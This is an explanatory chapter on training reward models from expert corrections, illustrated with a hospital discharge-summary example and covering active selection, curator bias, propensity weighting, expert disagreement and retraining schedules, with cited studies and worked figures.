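Random choice takes no extra work and produces a varied sample. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) compared it with active learning on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For active learning, their software repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, until the reward model had 4,096 labels. They tried selecting by entropy, by ensemble disagreement, and by a rule that follows the preferences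 of one randomly chosen member of the ensemble. None of these methods did significantly better than random choice.

Disagreement within the ensemble predicted its errors poorly. In a second experiment, Gleave and Irving used a reward model trained on all the data as the labeller, so they knew exactly how wrong each prediction was. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. They suspect that the members were too alike because all started from the same pre-trained language model. An ensemble of heads on one frozen network would probably have this problem too, because every head would miss an error that the network has no feature for, and the heads would agree despite being wrong.

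A selection rule can also favour noisy comparisons over informative ones. Gleave and Irving think entropy failed because it favoured comparisons on which human labels were close to random, like the one with the wordy summary B. Outliers cause a similar problem for rules that reward unusual features. Suppose the tool garbles a draft, and comparing it with another gives d = (6, −6) and p = 50%. In the example above, this comparison would raise the determinant to 21, against 1.70 for Q, so it would go to the top of the queue even though the team may learn only that the tool garbled a draft.

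These problems are worse when the first model is poor. With only ten paediatric corrections, the hospital's reward models can't reliably score children's summaries or pick which ones experts should review next. Even ranking by entropy requires a decent estimate of p. A team can avoid the problem by choosing summaries at random until it has enough data for the selection rule to work, but it may run out of expert time first.

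Active selection doesn't necessarily work better with stronger models. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the policy as it learns. Their active rule chose the prompts with the most uncertain responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in predicted reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The researchers suggest that a capable policy already produces informative pairs, so selection adds little.

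Oh and colleagues found one exception. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection sometimes severely damaged the model's general ability. With one judge, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.55 points, with large differences between runs, while active selection left accuracy unchanged. Active selection may therefore protect fragile models, but the study tested only one active method, and all the judges were models.

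Some active rules beat random choice by a wide margin. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, using responses from 30 language models and another language model as judge. For each rule, they trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on the rule's pairs. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | What it pairs | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model |
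|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | The two with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely winner and a likely loser | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for the policy and no better for the reward model. Choosing pairs with large gaps in quality worked best for both, and 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way trained a better policy than 60,000 random ones. This is probably because a large gap gives a clearer training signal than a small difference between two good answers.

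This seems to conflict with the result from Oh and colleagues, whose rule also favoured large gaps. The difference may come from the pool, since thirty models of very different quality produce larger gaps than repeated attempts by one model. The hospital has one tool, so it is closer to the less successful experiment.

Doubts about active learning extend to medical images. According to *nnActive* (2025), a framework for testing active learning on three-dimensional scans, researchers haven't agreed on whether it consistently beats random choice. Some earlier studies used a random baseline that ignored how little of a scan contains the organ or tumour of interest, which makes active learning look better than it is. The title of a follow-up, *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), suggests that beating random choice has been difficult.

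For the hospital, the evidence favours selecting items for review at random within each department by default, perhaps with extra reviews for paediatrics. Ye and Benton's null result with written critiques also supports this.

### Letting a language model label first

Targeted review has worked better when people only correct a model's labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better output in every pair of a dataset, then trained a reward model on those choices and used it to score the same pairs. A pair's margin is the score of the output GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. A large positive margin means the choice fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other choices and is probably right, while a margin near or below zero means it doesn't fit.

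When the software sorts all the pairs by margin and plots them, the curve has two bends. Labels before the first bend, the "elbow", are mostly right, and errors are common after the second, the "knee". If the elbow is at a margin of +2, the software reverses labels with margins below −2 without asking anyone, and people start checking from −2, where the right answer is less obvious.

The next reward model trains on the human labels and on GPT-4o's more reliable ones. In the main tests of the method's parts, the software counted each human label four times to keep the far more numerous machine labels from dominating, and it left out some of the doubtful machine labels. The process then repeats, usually for about five rounds.

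Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. They used the datasets' existing human labels.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with a human label | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after targeted labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
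| Gain per human label, compared with random choice | 15.9 times | 5.3 times |
| Win rate of a policy trained on the result | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate of a policy trained on all the human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates measure how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, preferred a policy's responses to those of the model before preference training. Xu and colleagues suspect that their policies beat the ones trained entirely on human labels because the method filters out some of the noise in those labels.

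Repeating the human labels and removing doubtful machine labels mattered as much as choosing which examples humans label. In a test of the method's parts on HH-RLHF, five rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels. A team that only adds a few expert labels to many machine labels may see almost no benefit.

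Seven per cent can still be a lot of work. If Xu and colleagues used the same 93,000 training comparisons as Gleave and Irving, seven per cent is about 6,500 labels, or two and a half years of reviews at the hospital.

The method will also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently, because it looks for labels that don't fit the pattern. If GPT-4o always labels the adult dose as better because it sounds more standard, the reward model learns the same preference, the margins are large, and no paediatrician sees those pairs. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the confident labels, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, so it may catch a general misunderstanding and miss a rare one.

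### How long each review takes

Most of these studies count labels, as if each one took the same amount of time. Chen, Lask and colleagues (2017), in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition*, instead measured the time two nurses spent marking medical problems, treatments and lab tests in hospital notes. Software used their marks to train a model to find such terms.

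The active method, CAUSE, grouped similar sentences into clusters, ranked the clusters by average uncertainty, and took the most uncertain sentence from each of the top ones. In a simulation that counted words, it beat random choice, with a final F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both missed and wrong terms) of 0.713 against 0.696. Choosing by uncertainty without clusters ended at 0.697, about the same as random choice, and did worse over the whole run. Chen and colleagues point out that similar sentences have similar uncertainty scores, so a batch can repeat the same terms.

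Each nurse then worked for two hours with random sentences and, a week later, for two hours with sentences chosen by CAUSE.

| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences annotated | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Words per sentence | 12.2 | 27.0 | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Terms marked | 945 | 926 | 882 | 948 |
| Final accuracy of the model | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

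CAUSE did better with one nurse and worse with the other. The sentences it chose were more than twice as long and held nearly three times as many terms, so the nurses got through far fewer of them and marked about the same number of terms in total. They also read more slowly, at about 54 words a minute instead of 62 to 68. Both nurses used CAUSE second, so practice may have improved its results. Two nurses are too few to settle the question, but the study shows how a method that needs fewer labels can fail to save time when people do the annotation.

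One improvement is to divide the expected benefit of each review by the minutes it will take. Suppose summary C, with its gain of 0.36 bits, takes nine minutes to check, while some shorter drafts each offer 0.15 bits and take two and a half minutes. C gives 0.04 bits a minute and the short drafts give 0.06, so the short drafts should go first. A later version of CAUSE that accounted for annotation time did beat random choice in a user study, cutting the time needed by 20.5% to 30.2%.

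It is hard to estimate how many minutes a review will take. MITRE, an American research organisation, found that annotation times vary widely and are hard to predict, and considered cost-aware active learning unlikely to work. It also found that the number of edits was a decent guide to the time. The hospital doesn't know that number before the review, but a model that predicts how much editing will be needed could give a rough estimate.

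Software can also shorten each review by suggesting annotations for the reviewer to accept or change. In tests of *Markup*, a web tool for annotating clinic letters, suggestions reduced the mean time for a set of letters from about 48 minutes to 37, but only two people took part. Suggestions can also bias reviewers towards the suggested answer.

### Choosing the form of the question

A specialist who won't rewrite a paragraph may still mark the sentence that is wrong. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a method that chooses which situations to ask about and what kind of feedback to request. The simulated robots had to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. A robot could ask a person to approve an action, correct it, choose the safer of two actions or demonstrate a safe one. Some versions of these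 requests also asked how serious the damage was.

The software first groups similar situations into clusters and takes more questions from clusters where earlier feedback revealed the most mistakes. It then picks the format with the highest value of

(chance of an answer) / (gap × cost) + √(log t / n)

where t is the current round and n is the number of times people have answered in that format. The gap measures how far the robot's predictions still are from the feedback after training on it. Anand and Saisubramanian call this quantity information gain, but the printed formula divides by it, so a format does better when the robot has learned to match its answers closely. The last term favours formats that the robot has rarely tried, much as the bandit algorithm for choosing among policies did.

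Suppose the hospital is in round 10. Its specialists answer 80% of requests for approval, each of which takes 1 unit of effort and leaves a gap of 0.5. They answer 40% of requests for a correction, each of which takes 4 units and leaves a gap of 0.05. Approval has been useful five times and correction four times. The values are 1.6 + 0.68 = 2.28 for approval and 2.0 + 0.76 = 2.76 for correction, so the software requests a correction. On a busy day, when the chance of getting a correction falls to 20%, its value drops to 1.76 and the software should request approval instead.

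In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. When the robots used only one format, corrections taught them to avoid damage with the least feedback, while approvals required many more questions. Combining formats often helped, but the best order differed between tasks. For example, demonstrations worked better before corrections in one task and after them in another.

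When the simulated people answered, they did so with unrealistic speed and accuracy. The robot also knew in advance how likely they were to answer in each format, and that likelihood never changed. A specialist's willingness to write a correction may depend on how many patients are waiting. Anand and Saisubramanian haven't yet tested the method with real users.

A simpler approach is to offer every format and let the expert choose, much as Kreutzer and colleagues let translators choose between marking and correcting. A specialist could retype a wrong dose, mark a confusing paragraph, or leave a comment about something missing. The screen should also show the medication chart. It should have a button for approving a draft, so the team can tell a good draft from an unread one.

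### Twenty minutes after three weeks away

Suppose the hospital's paediatrician has twenty free minutes and last reviewed a draft three weeks ago. The tool has written about 750 paediatric summaries since then. She shouldn't spend any of those twenty minutes waiting for software to select which ones she reads.

Chen and colleagues solved this by running annotation and training in parallel. As soon as a nurse submitted a sentence, the next one appeared from the latest finished ranking. Once five newly submitted sentences had accumulated and the software was free, it retrained the model and ranked the remaining sentences again. The drawback is that a nurse may see a few sentences that an up-to-date model would have skipped. For an expert who comes every three weeks, the team can prepare the queue the night before.

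The paediatrician may also be out of practice. Chen's nurses warmed up before each main session, even though the sessions were only a week apart, by comparing their marks with reference answers for 15 to 30 minutes and then doing two 15-minute practice rounds. The paediatrician doesn't have time for a warm-up that long, so her queue has to start with something both useful and easy.

| Minutes | What she sees | Reason |
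|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | A new draft similar to one she corrected last time | Reminds her of the task and shows whether the tool still makes the error |
| 2–5 | A draft chosen at random | Gives the team an unbiased check on quality |
| 5–17 | Four short drafts from different clusters, largest cluster first | Covers the most common kinds of patient |
| 17–20 | Single doses or diagnoses, each beside the relevant line of the record | Fits whatever time is left |

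The random draft comes early because a colleague may call her away after ten minutes. The four short drafts come from large clusters rather than the top of an uncertainty ranking because the reward models have seen only ten paediatric corrections, too few to make their uncertainty estimates reliable. Clustering needs only the text of the summaries.

This schedule is a guess, and the team should adjust it after watching her use it. If she spends six minutes on each "short" draft, she will finish only two of the four, and the queue should give her fewer drafts or ask for marks instead of rewrites. If she approves all four within a minute, the team should find out whether the drafts were good or she was rushing.

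## Bias from who corrects and what they correct

The hospital's team can plan the paediatrician's queue, but she decides which drafts to read closely, which faults to fix and how to word each fix. The other two specialists also choose their own drafts. Curator bias is the distortion that these choices introduce into the training data. A reward model cannot separate this distortion from real differences in quality, because it learns only from the chosen drafts and corrections.

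### Where the bias comes from

The bias starts with which drafts experts open. The cardiologist opened 28% of her department's drafts and the paediatrician 1% of hers, so the corrections mostly concern heart patients. Users of consumer products are also selective about when they give feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that people often skipped the thumbs-up button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore favoured long answers over useful questions. People also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of approval to disapproval varied so much between types of task that a reward model could do well by recognising the task and ignoring the reply's quality. The developers stopped training directly on these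 signals and used them only to help rank candidate responses.

Experts are also more likely to fix faults that are easy to see. Suppose 100 drafts misspell a drug's name and another 100 omit a dangerous interaction between two drugs. If the specialists catch 90 of the misspellings and 20 of the omissions, the reward model gets 4.5 times as many corrections for spelling as for missing interactions. The team can measure this bias by planting known faults in copies of some drafts, keeping those copies out of patients' records, and counting how many faults of each kind the specialists find.

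One expert who makes many corrections can outweigh everyone else. One physician wrote about a third of the comments that Dai and colleagues collected across a hospital system. The cardiologist made 70 of the hospital's 120 corrections. If she dislikes abbreviations, the reward model will probably learn to penalise them, whatever her two colleagues think.

Her dislike of abbreviations may be only a matter of style, and corrections aren't labelled as style or substance. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and compared their corrections with what the fully trained robot would have done in the same situations. The actions often differed, although people and robot both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. The researchers think people were often steering towards a different but equally good solution, such as grasping an object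 from the left instead of the right.

Feedback on text can be just as personal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to classify negative feedback from real chat logs by whether it should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of it as applying to everyone. The rest was like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. A person who checked 165 of the model's classifications agreed with 86% of them.

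The last source of bias is the draft. Someone who reads a draft before forming her own view tends to end up closer to it than she otherwise would, which psychologists call anchoring. The cardiologist may accept a sentence she would never have written. A policy that imitates her edited summaries then relearns its own habits as if she had endorsed them. Anchoring biases preference pairs less, because they indicate only that her version is better than the draft.

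To measure how strongly drafts influence the expert, the team could take 40 similar heart patients and give her drafts with diet advice for 20 chosen at random and drafts without it for the other 20. Suppose the advice appears in 12 of her final versions when the draft included it and in 2 when it didn't. Including the advice in the draft would then have raised its frequency in her final versions by 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 25 to 75. Part of that gap may come from reluctance to spend time deleting a harmless sentence, but the effect on the training data is the same.

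### What silence means

A draft that nobody changed may be good. It may also be unread, or have a fault that wasn't worth the trouble of fixing.

Some robotics researchers treat silence as approval. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, trained a model car, a tenth of full size, while a human expert watched it drive and took over when necessary. Their method gives each action a in situation s a cost, Q(s, a), and turns the expert's behaviour into three constraints:

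- While the expert lets the car drive, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- During a takeover, the expert's action costs less than any alternative.

B is the threshold for "good enough". The researchers counted the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead.

The car drove more smoothly when it learned from silence (the periods when the expert did not take over) as well as from takeovers. Its steering had a jerkiness of 0.0135, against 0.0217 for the car trained only on takeovers and 0.0114 for the human. The car trained only on takeovers weaved because nearly all its examples were emergency recoveries. However, it needed 223 steps of human control to learn a right turn without collisions, compared with 311 for the car that also learned from silence. In simulation, by contrast, learning from silence needed the least help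 from the expert.

The method assumes that the expert takes over as soon as the car leaves the acceptable range, and Spencer and colleagues say it works when the expert is consistent. Real people seem to react differently. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People intervened when the robot had made no progress for a while, so a poor action could easily go uncorrected.

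They then simulated users who intervene when progress stalls, and these ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did. Simulated users who reacted to single bad actions matched the human ranking less well. The test covered only six algorithms, though, and the researchers had tuned the simulated users on human data. *MILE* (2025) also models when people take over, and in a user study it predicted takeovers better than always guessing that no takeover would occur.

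The expert with the car was at least watching. Nobody opened 3,600 of the hospital's 4,000 drafts, and silence about those says nothing about their quality. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat this as a problem of missing data. They study praise, such as a user copying a response, which happens only if the user likes the response and also bothers to act. Corrections are the mirror image. They appear only if a draft has a fault and someone both reads it and fixes it. If f is the probability of a fault and t the probability that an expert reviews the draft and would fix any fault in it, then

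P(fault | no correction) = f(1 − t) / (1 − f·t)

Suppose that the unopened drafts resemble the opened ones in the same department and that the specialists fix every fault they see. In cardiology, 25% of drafts have a fault (f) and the specialists open 28% of all drafts (t), so 19% of the uncorrected drafts have a fault. In paediatrics, 50% of drafts have a fault and the specialists open only 1%, so 50% of the uncorrected drafts have a fault.

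| Department | Uncorrected drafts | Opened and left alone | Unopened, probably good | Unopened, probably faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 930 | 210 | 540 | 180 |
| Nephrology | 960 | 60 | 540 | 360 |
| Paediatrics | 1,990 | 10 | 990 | 990 |
| All | 3,880 | 280 | 2,070 | 1,530 |

If the team counted every uncorrected draft as approved, 1,530 of its 3,880 approvals (39%) would be wrong. The reward model would also learn to rank the specialties in the wrong order. The specialists corrected 7% of all cardiology drafts, 4% of nephrology drafts and 0.5% of paediatric drafts, so paediatrics would look safest, even though half of the paediatric drafts that anyone read needed correcting.

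The 280 drafts that specialists opened and left alone are much better evidence. Even if the specialists had fixed only 80% of the faults they saw, about 30 of those drafts (11%) would be faulty. Spencer and colleagues' approach is therefore reasonable for drafts that someone has read, but not for unread ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested several ways of handling missing feedback. They took three public datasets with known labels and hid most of the labels, leaving only some of the good responses marked as praised. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

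| Method | How it treats responses without praise | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | As bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Propensity weighting | As bad, but with weights for how likely a response was to get feedback | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| NNPU | As unlabelled, each with the same chance of being good | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM (their method) | As unlabelled, with a separate estimate of quality and of propensity for each | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

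Propensity weighting alone hardly helped, because it still counted silence as disapproval. ImplicitRM did best, but the feedback was simulated. The proof that it is unbiased also assumes that it has already correctly estimated which responses are good and which users would have acted. Feedback alone can't guarantee correct estimates, because it reveals only the product of the two probabilities. For example, a correction rate of 0.5% could mean that half the drafts are faulty and experts review 1% of them, or that 1% are faulty and experts review half. The hospital can avoid the problem by recording which drafts its specialists open.

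### Weighting by propensity

With that record, the team can estimate how many drafts really need correcting. The specialists corrected 120 of the 400 drafts they opened, or 30%. However, 280 of those 400 came from cardiology, which writes only a quarter of the hospital's drafts. Weighting each department by its share of all drafts gives

(0.25 × 1,000 + 0.40 × 1,000 + 0.50 × 2,000) / 4,000 = 41%

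The team gets the same result by dividing each correction by its propensity, or chance of review.

| Department | Propensity | Drafts that each reviewed one stands for | Corrections | Estimated drafts needing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 28% | 3.6 | 70 | 250 |
| Nephrology | 10% | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| Paediatrics | 1% | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All | | | 120 | 1,650 |

This works because a draft with propensity e has a probability e of entering the data and counts 1/e times when it does. On average, it counts exactly once. The same weights can go into training:

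loss = (1 / N) · Σ (loss on a reviewed draft / its propensity)

where N is the number of all drafts, here 4,000, and the sum runs over the 400 that someone reviewed.

Weighting makes the estimate less stable because each reviewed paediatric summary now represents 100. If the paediatrician had judged one of them differently, the estimate would have moved by 2.5 percentage points, while one cardiology summary moves it by less than 0.1. The 95% interval for the weighted estimate runs from about 30% to 53%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 20 paediatric reviews. The unweighted figure has a narrower interval, from about 26% to 34%, but it describes the drafts the specialists opened rather than all the drafts the tool wrote.

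Doubly robust estimation is meant to reduce this instability. A model predicts the verdict on all 4,000 drafts, and the team applies the propensity weights only to the model's errors on the reviewed drafts. If the predictions are good, those errors are small, so the weight of 100 multiplies small numbers. But a model with only ten paediatric corrections to learn from won't predict well. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests, the basic version of the method beat the naive one on only one of three datasets.

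Propensity weighting also assumes that the specialists chose drafts at random within each department. Suppose a nurse had flagged suspicious summaries and the paediatrician mostly opened those. If only 25% of all paediatric drafts needed correcting, the true figure for the hospital would be 29%, and the weighted estimate of 41% would be much further off than the raw 30%. Software can estimate finer propensities from a draft's length, ward or time of day, but not from a doctor's hunch, because hunches aren't recorded.

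### A random audit sample

A small random sample makes that assumption unnecessary. If the team picks 100 of the 4,000 drafts at random and the specialists give a verdict on every one, it can estimate the share that needs correcting to within about 10 percentage points. That is slightly better than the estimate from the 400 self-chosen reviews with propensity weights. The 100 reviews would take about two weeks at the specialists' usual rate. If that is too much work, the one random draft in each of the paediatrician's sessions will build up the same kind of sample more slowly.

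The audit also shows how the experts choose drafts. Suppose 15 of 50 audited paediatric drafts need correcting (30%), and 10 of the 20 that the paediatrician picked herself do (50%). This would suggest that she tends to pick bad drafts, although with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance.

However, the specialists have to finish the whole sample. If they skip the long or dull drafts, the sample is no longer random. An audit of this size can also easily miss rare dangers. If one draft in 200 contains a dangerous dose, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. The team therefore still needs the corrections experts make when something looks wrong.

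### When experts disagree

Random sampling doesn't show whether another specialist would have given the same verdicts. Some physicians in the Davis pilot rewrote far more of the scribe's notes than others did, but they had different patients and notes, so nobody can tell how much of the variation came from the physicians themselves. To find out, a team has to give the same outputs to more than one specialist.

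Suppose the hospital brings in a second cardiologist, and both read the same 40 drafts. The first corrects 16 and the second corrects 10, with 8 corrected by both. They agree on 30 drafts (the 8 and the 22 that neither corrects), or 75%. Chance alone would produce 55% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Fleiss's, is 0.44. This is close to the 0.47 among CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators.

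The team should then read the 10 drafts on which they disagree. If the first cardiologist changed only wording, she probably has strong views on style. If she corrected doses, her colleague missed those errors, and capture–recapture, a method from wildlife surveys, can estimate how many faulty drafts both missed. The first cardiologist corrected 8 of the 10 drafts that the second corrected, or 80%. If she catches 80% of all faulty drafts and she corrected 16, there are 20 in total. The two found 18 between them, so about 2 of the 22 drafts that neither corrected are faulty. This assumes they miss faults independently. If some faults are hard for both to spot, the real number is higher.

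Some disagreement comes from experts being inconsistent. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, translators who corrected the same sentence twice didn't always correct it the same way. A team can check for this by putting a few drafts that each expert has already corrected back into that expert's queue.

The simplest way to limit a prolific expert's influence is to cap her share of the training weight. To bring the cardiologist down from 58% to 40%, the team would give each of her corrections a weight of 0.48. The weighted data would still be equivalent to about 105 equally weighted corrections, so the cap loses little information. But it would reduce her influence just as much if she were the most careful of the three experts.

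A reward model can instead include a term for each expert. Using a list of features φ(x, y), the score that expert e would give is

r_e(x, y) = (w + v_e) · φ(x, y)

where w holds the weights that all the experts share and v_e holds expert e's departures from them. Training penalises large values of v_e, so the model puts as much as it can into w, and the team later scores outputs with w alone. A single number for each expert's strictness wouldn't be enough, because it would raise or lower both scores in a preference pair equally and cancel out.

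Suppose the cardiologist's edits imply a weight of 3 on short sentences and the other specialists' edits imply 0. Pooling all 120 corrections would give a weight of 1.75, because she made 70 of them. With separate terms and a light penalty, the shared weight would be about 1, the plain average of the three experts. But each department has only one specialist, so overlapping reviews are needed to tell whether short sentences are her personal preference or a requirement for cardiology summaries.

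Results from *TIGER* and from Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that modelling raters separately helps, but neither shows how much of the disagreement among medical specialists a per-expert term would capture.

Sometimes the team should keep the disagreement. If one doctor leaves a dose at 5 mg and another changes it to 2.5 mg, the average of 3.75 mg is wrong for both. A majority vote can also go wrong, since two generalists may outvote the only nephrologist who noticed a danger to the kidneys. An alternative is to store every verdict and train the model to predict the share of experts who would approve. With q as the observed share and p as the prediction, the loss is

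loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p equals q. If two experts out of three approve a draft, the model learns to predict 67% for drafts like it. The hospital can then send summaries that are likely to divide its experts to a senior doctor. The *HelpSteer3* researchers did the opposite when they kept comments only from the three people whose ratings agreed best, which makes the data cleaner but hides the cases where people disagree.

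### Feedback in chat logs

Feedback becomes much noisier when anybody can give it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied conversations from two public datasets, WildChat, where people used GPT models for free in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS, where people were mostly testing chatbots. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback was common, especially in later turns, but rarely positive. When GPT-4o-mini was used to detect feedback in these conversations, it caught only 36% of the turns that contained feedback, and 39% of the turns it flagged contained none.

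In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage harmful answers. A policy trained to repeat praised outputs would learn from these users, which is an extreme form of curator bias.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to requests that had led to a complaint, using either the request alone or both the request and the complaint. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate 20,000 of these answers. The table gives the WildChat results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

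| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints, written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

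Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of any new answers on WildBench. The LMSYS data showed the same drop on WildBench. Liu and colleagues offer one explanation, which is that WildBench users already state clearly what they want, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead. They had models revise answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. In real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of complaints when it saw them and 70% when it didn't, while the smaller one resolved 53% and 26%. For cases where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked a judge model which revision was better. The judge chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

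This may explain part of Liu and colleagues' result, but the evidence from real conversations is weak. A model also decided whether each complaint was resolved, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much higher on answers that the researchers had deliberately damaged (0.81), but the judge still chose the fixed answer only 55% of the time for the larger model, compared with 81% for the smaller one. Specialists' corrections should be less noisy than the public's complaints because specialists have no reason to encourage harmful answers, but neither study tested this.

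### Narrowing over repeated rounds

Curator bias can grow each time the loop repeats, because the policy learns from what experts approved and then gives them more of it to choose from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved where this leads. In their model, the policy produces K outputs, and a curator picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r for an output with reward r. The next policy learns to imitate the picks, and the process repeats. In each round, the average of e^r rises by at least

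((K − 1) / K) · variance of e^r / e^(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward that the original policy can reach. The average keeps rising as long as the outputs differ in reward, so those differences eventually disappear. If the original policy has some chance of producing top-scoring outputs, the final policy produces only those, in their original proportions. Outputs that the curator liked almost as much vanish too.

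Suppose the tool writes half of its summaries in style A and half in style B. Both are equally safe, but the cardiologist picks A over B 60% of the time. If she always chooses between two drafts, the share of style A, p, becomes p + 0.2p(1 − p) after each round. Her mild preference raises that share from 50% to 55% after one round, 60% after two, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty.

Mixing in reference data, such as human writing or outputs from the original policy, limits the drift. If λ is the ratio of curated data to reference data, Ferbach and colleagues show that

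KL divergence from the reference ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

as long as λ is below 1/(K − 1), which means that curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. If the hospital used two reference summaries for every curated one, style A would settle at about 52%.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the effect with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of object. A classifier curated the pictures, favouring those it could classify confidently, whatever they showed. Over ten rounds, some kinds of object became much more common than others because the classifier was more confident about them. When the training data included two real pictures for every curated one, the mix stayed roughly even. Real data may not be enough if some curators are hostile. In similar experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of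 real data failed to protect the model.

The proof assumes that each new policy copies the curated outputs perfectly and that the curator's taste never changes. It also covers only choices among the policy's own outputs, so it applies most directly to a team that trains its policy to imitate approved drafts. An expert who rewrites a draft can add something the policy would never have written, so corrections may narrow the policy's range less, or even widen it.

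The hospital could use old discharge summaries as its reference data. It should choose ones that doctors wrote before the tool arrived, because anchoring may have led doctors to repeat patterns from the tool's output in later ones.

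## When to retrain and how to check the update

In each round, the hospital's team has to decide when to train a new reward model and a new policy. If it retrains after every correction, it may fit the models to one doctor's slip or habit. If it waits, the tool keeps making a mistake that a specialist has already pointed out. At 500 summaries a week, a fault in 2% of them affects ten patients a week.

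Corrections can also go stale when the policy changes, because each one describes a draft by a particular version of the policy. This happens when the team retrains the policy or a vendor replaces the underlying language model. Time alone doesn't make a correction stale, but a correction can also become wrong if the hospital changes its standards, for example when a new guideline lowers a dose.

### Three triggers

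The simplest approach is to retrain on a fixed schedule. The hospital's weekly counts of corrections were 60, 4, 0, 22, 0, 0, 31 and 3, so if it retrained weekly, three of the eight runs would have no new data and two would have only three or four new corrections.

A small reward model can train on 120 corrections in minutes, so checking each new policy before release takes far longer than training. If the specialists check 50 cases per release, eight releases would require 400 reviews, as many as they completed in the eight weeks, and leave them no time to review the drafts in daily use.

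A trigger based on a count adapts to the experts' pace. If the team checks the total every Friday and retrains once it has 30 new corrections, it retrains in weeks 1 and 7. In between, 26 corrections sit unused, 4 from week 2 for five weeks and 22 from week 4 for three. The cardiologist also largely sets the schedule, because she makes most of the corrections.

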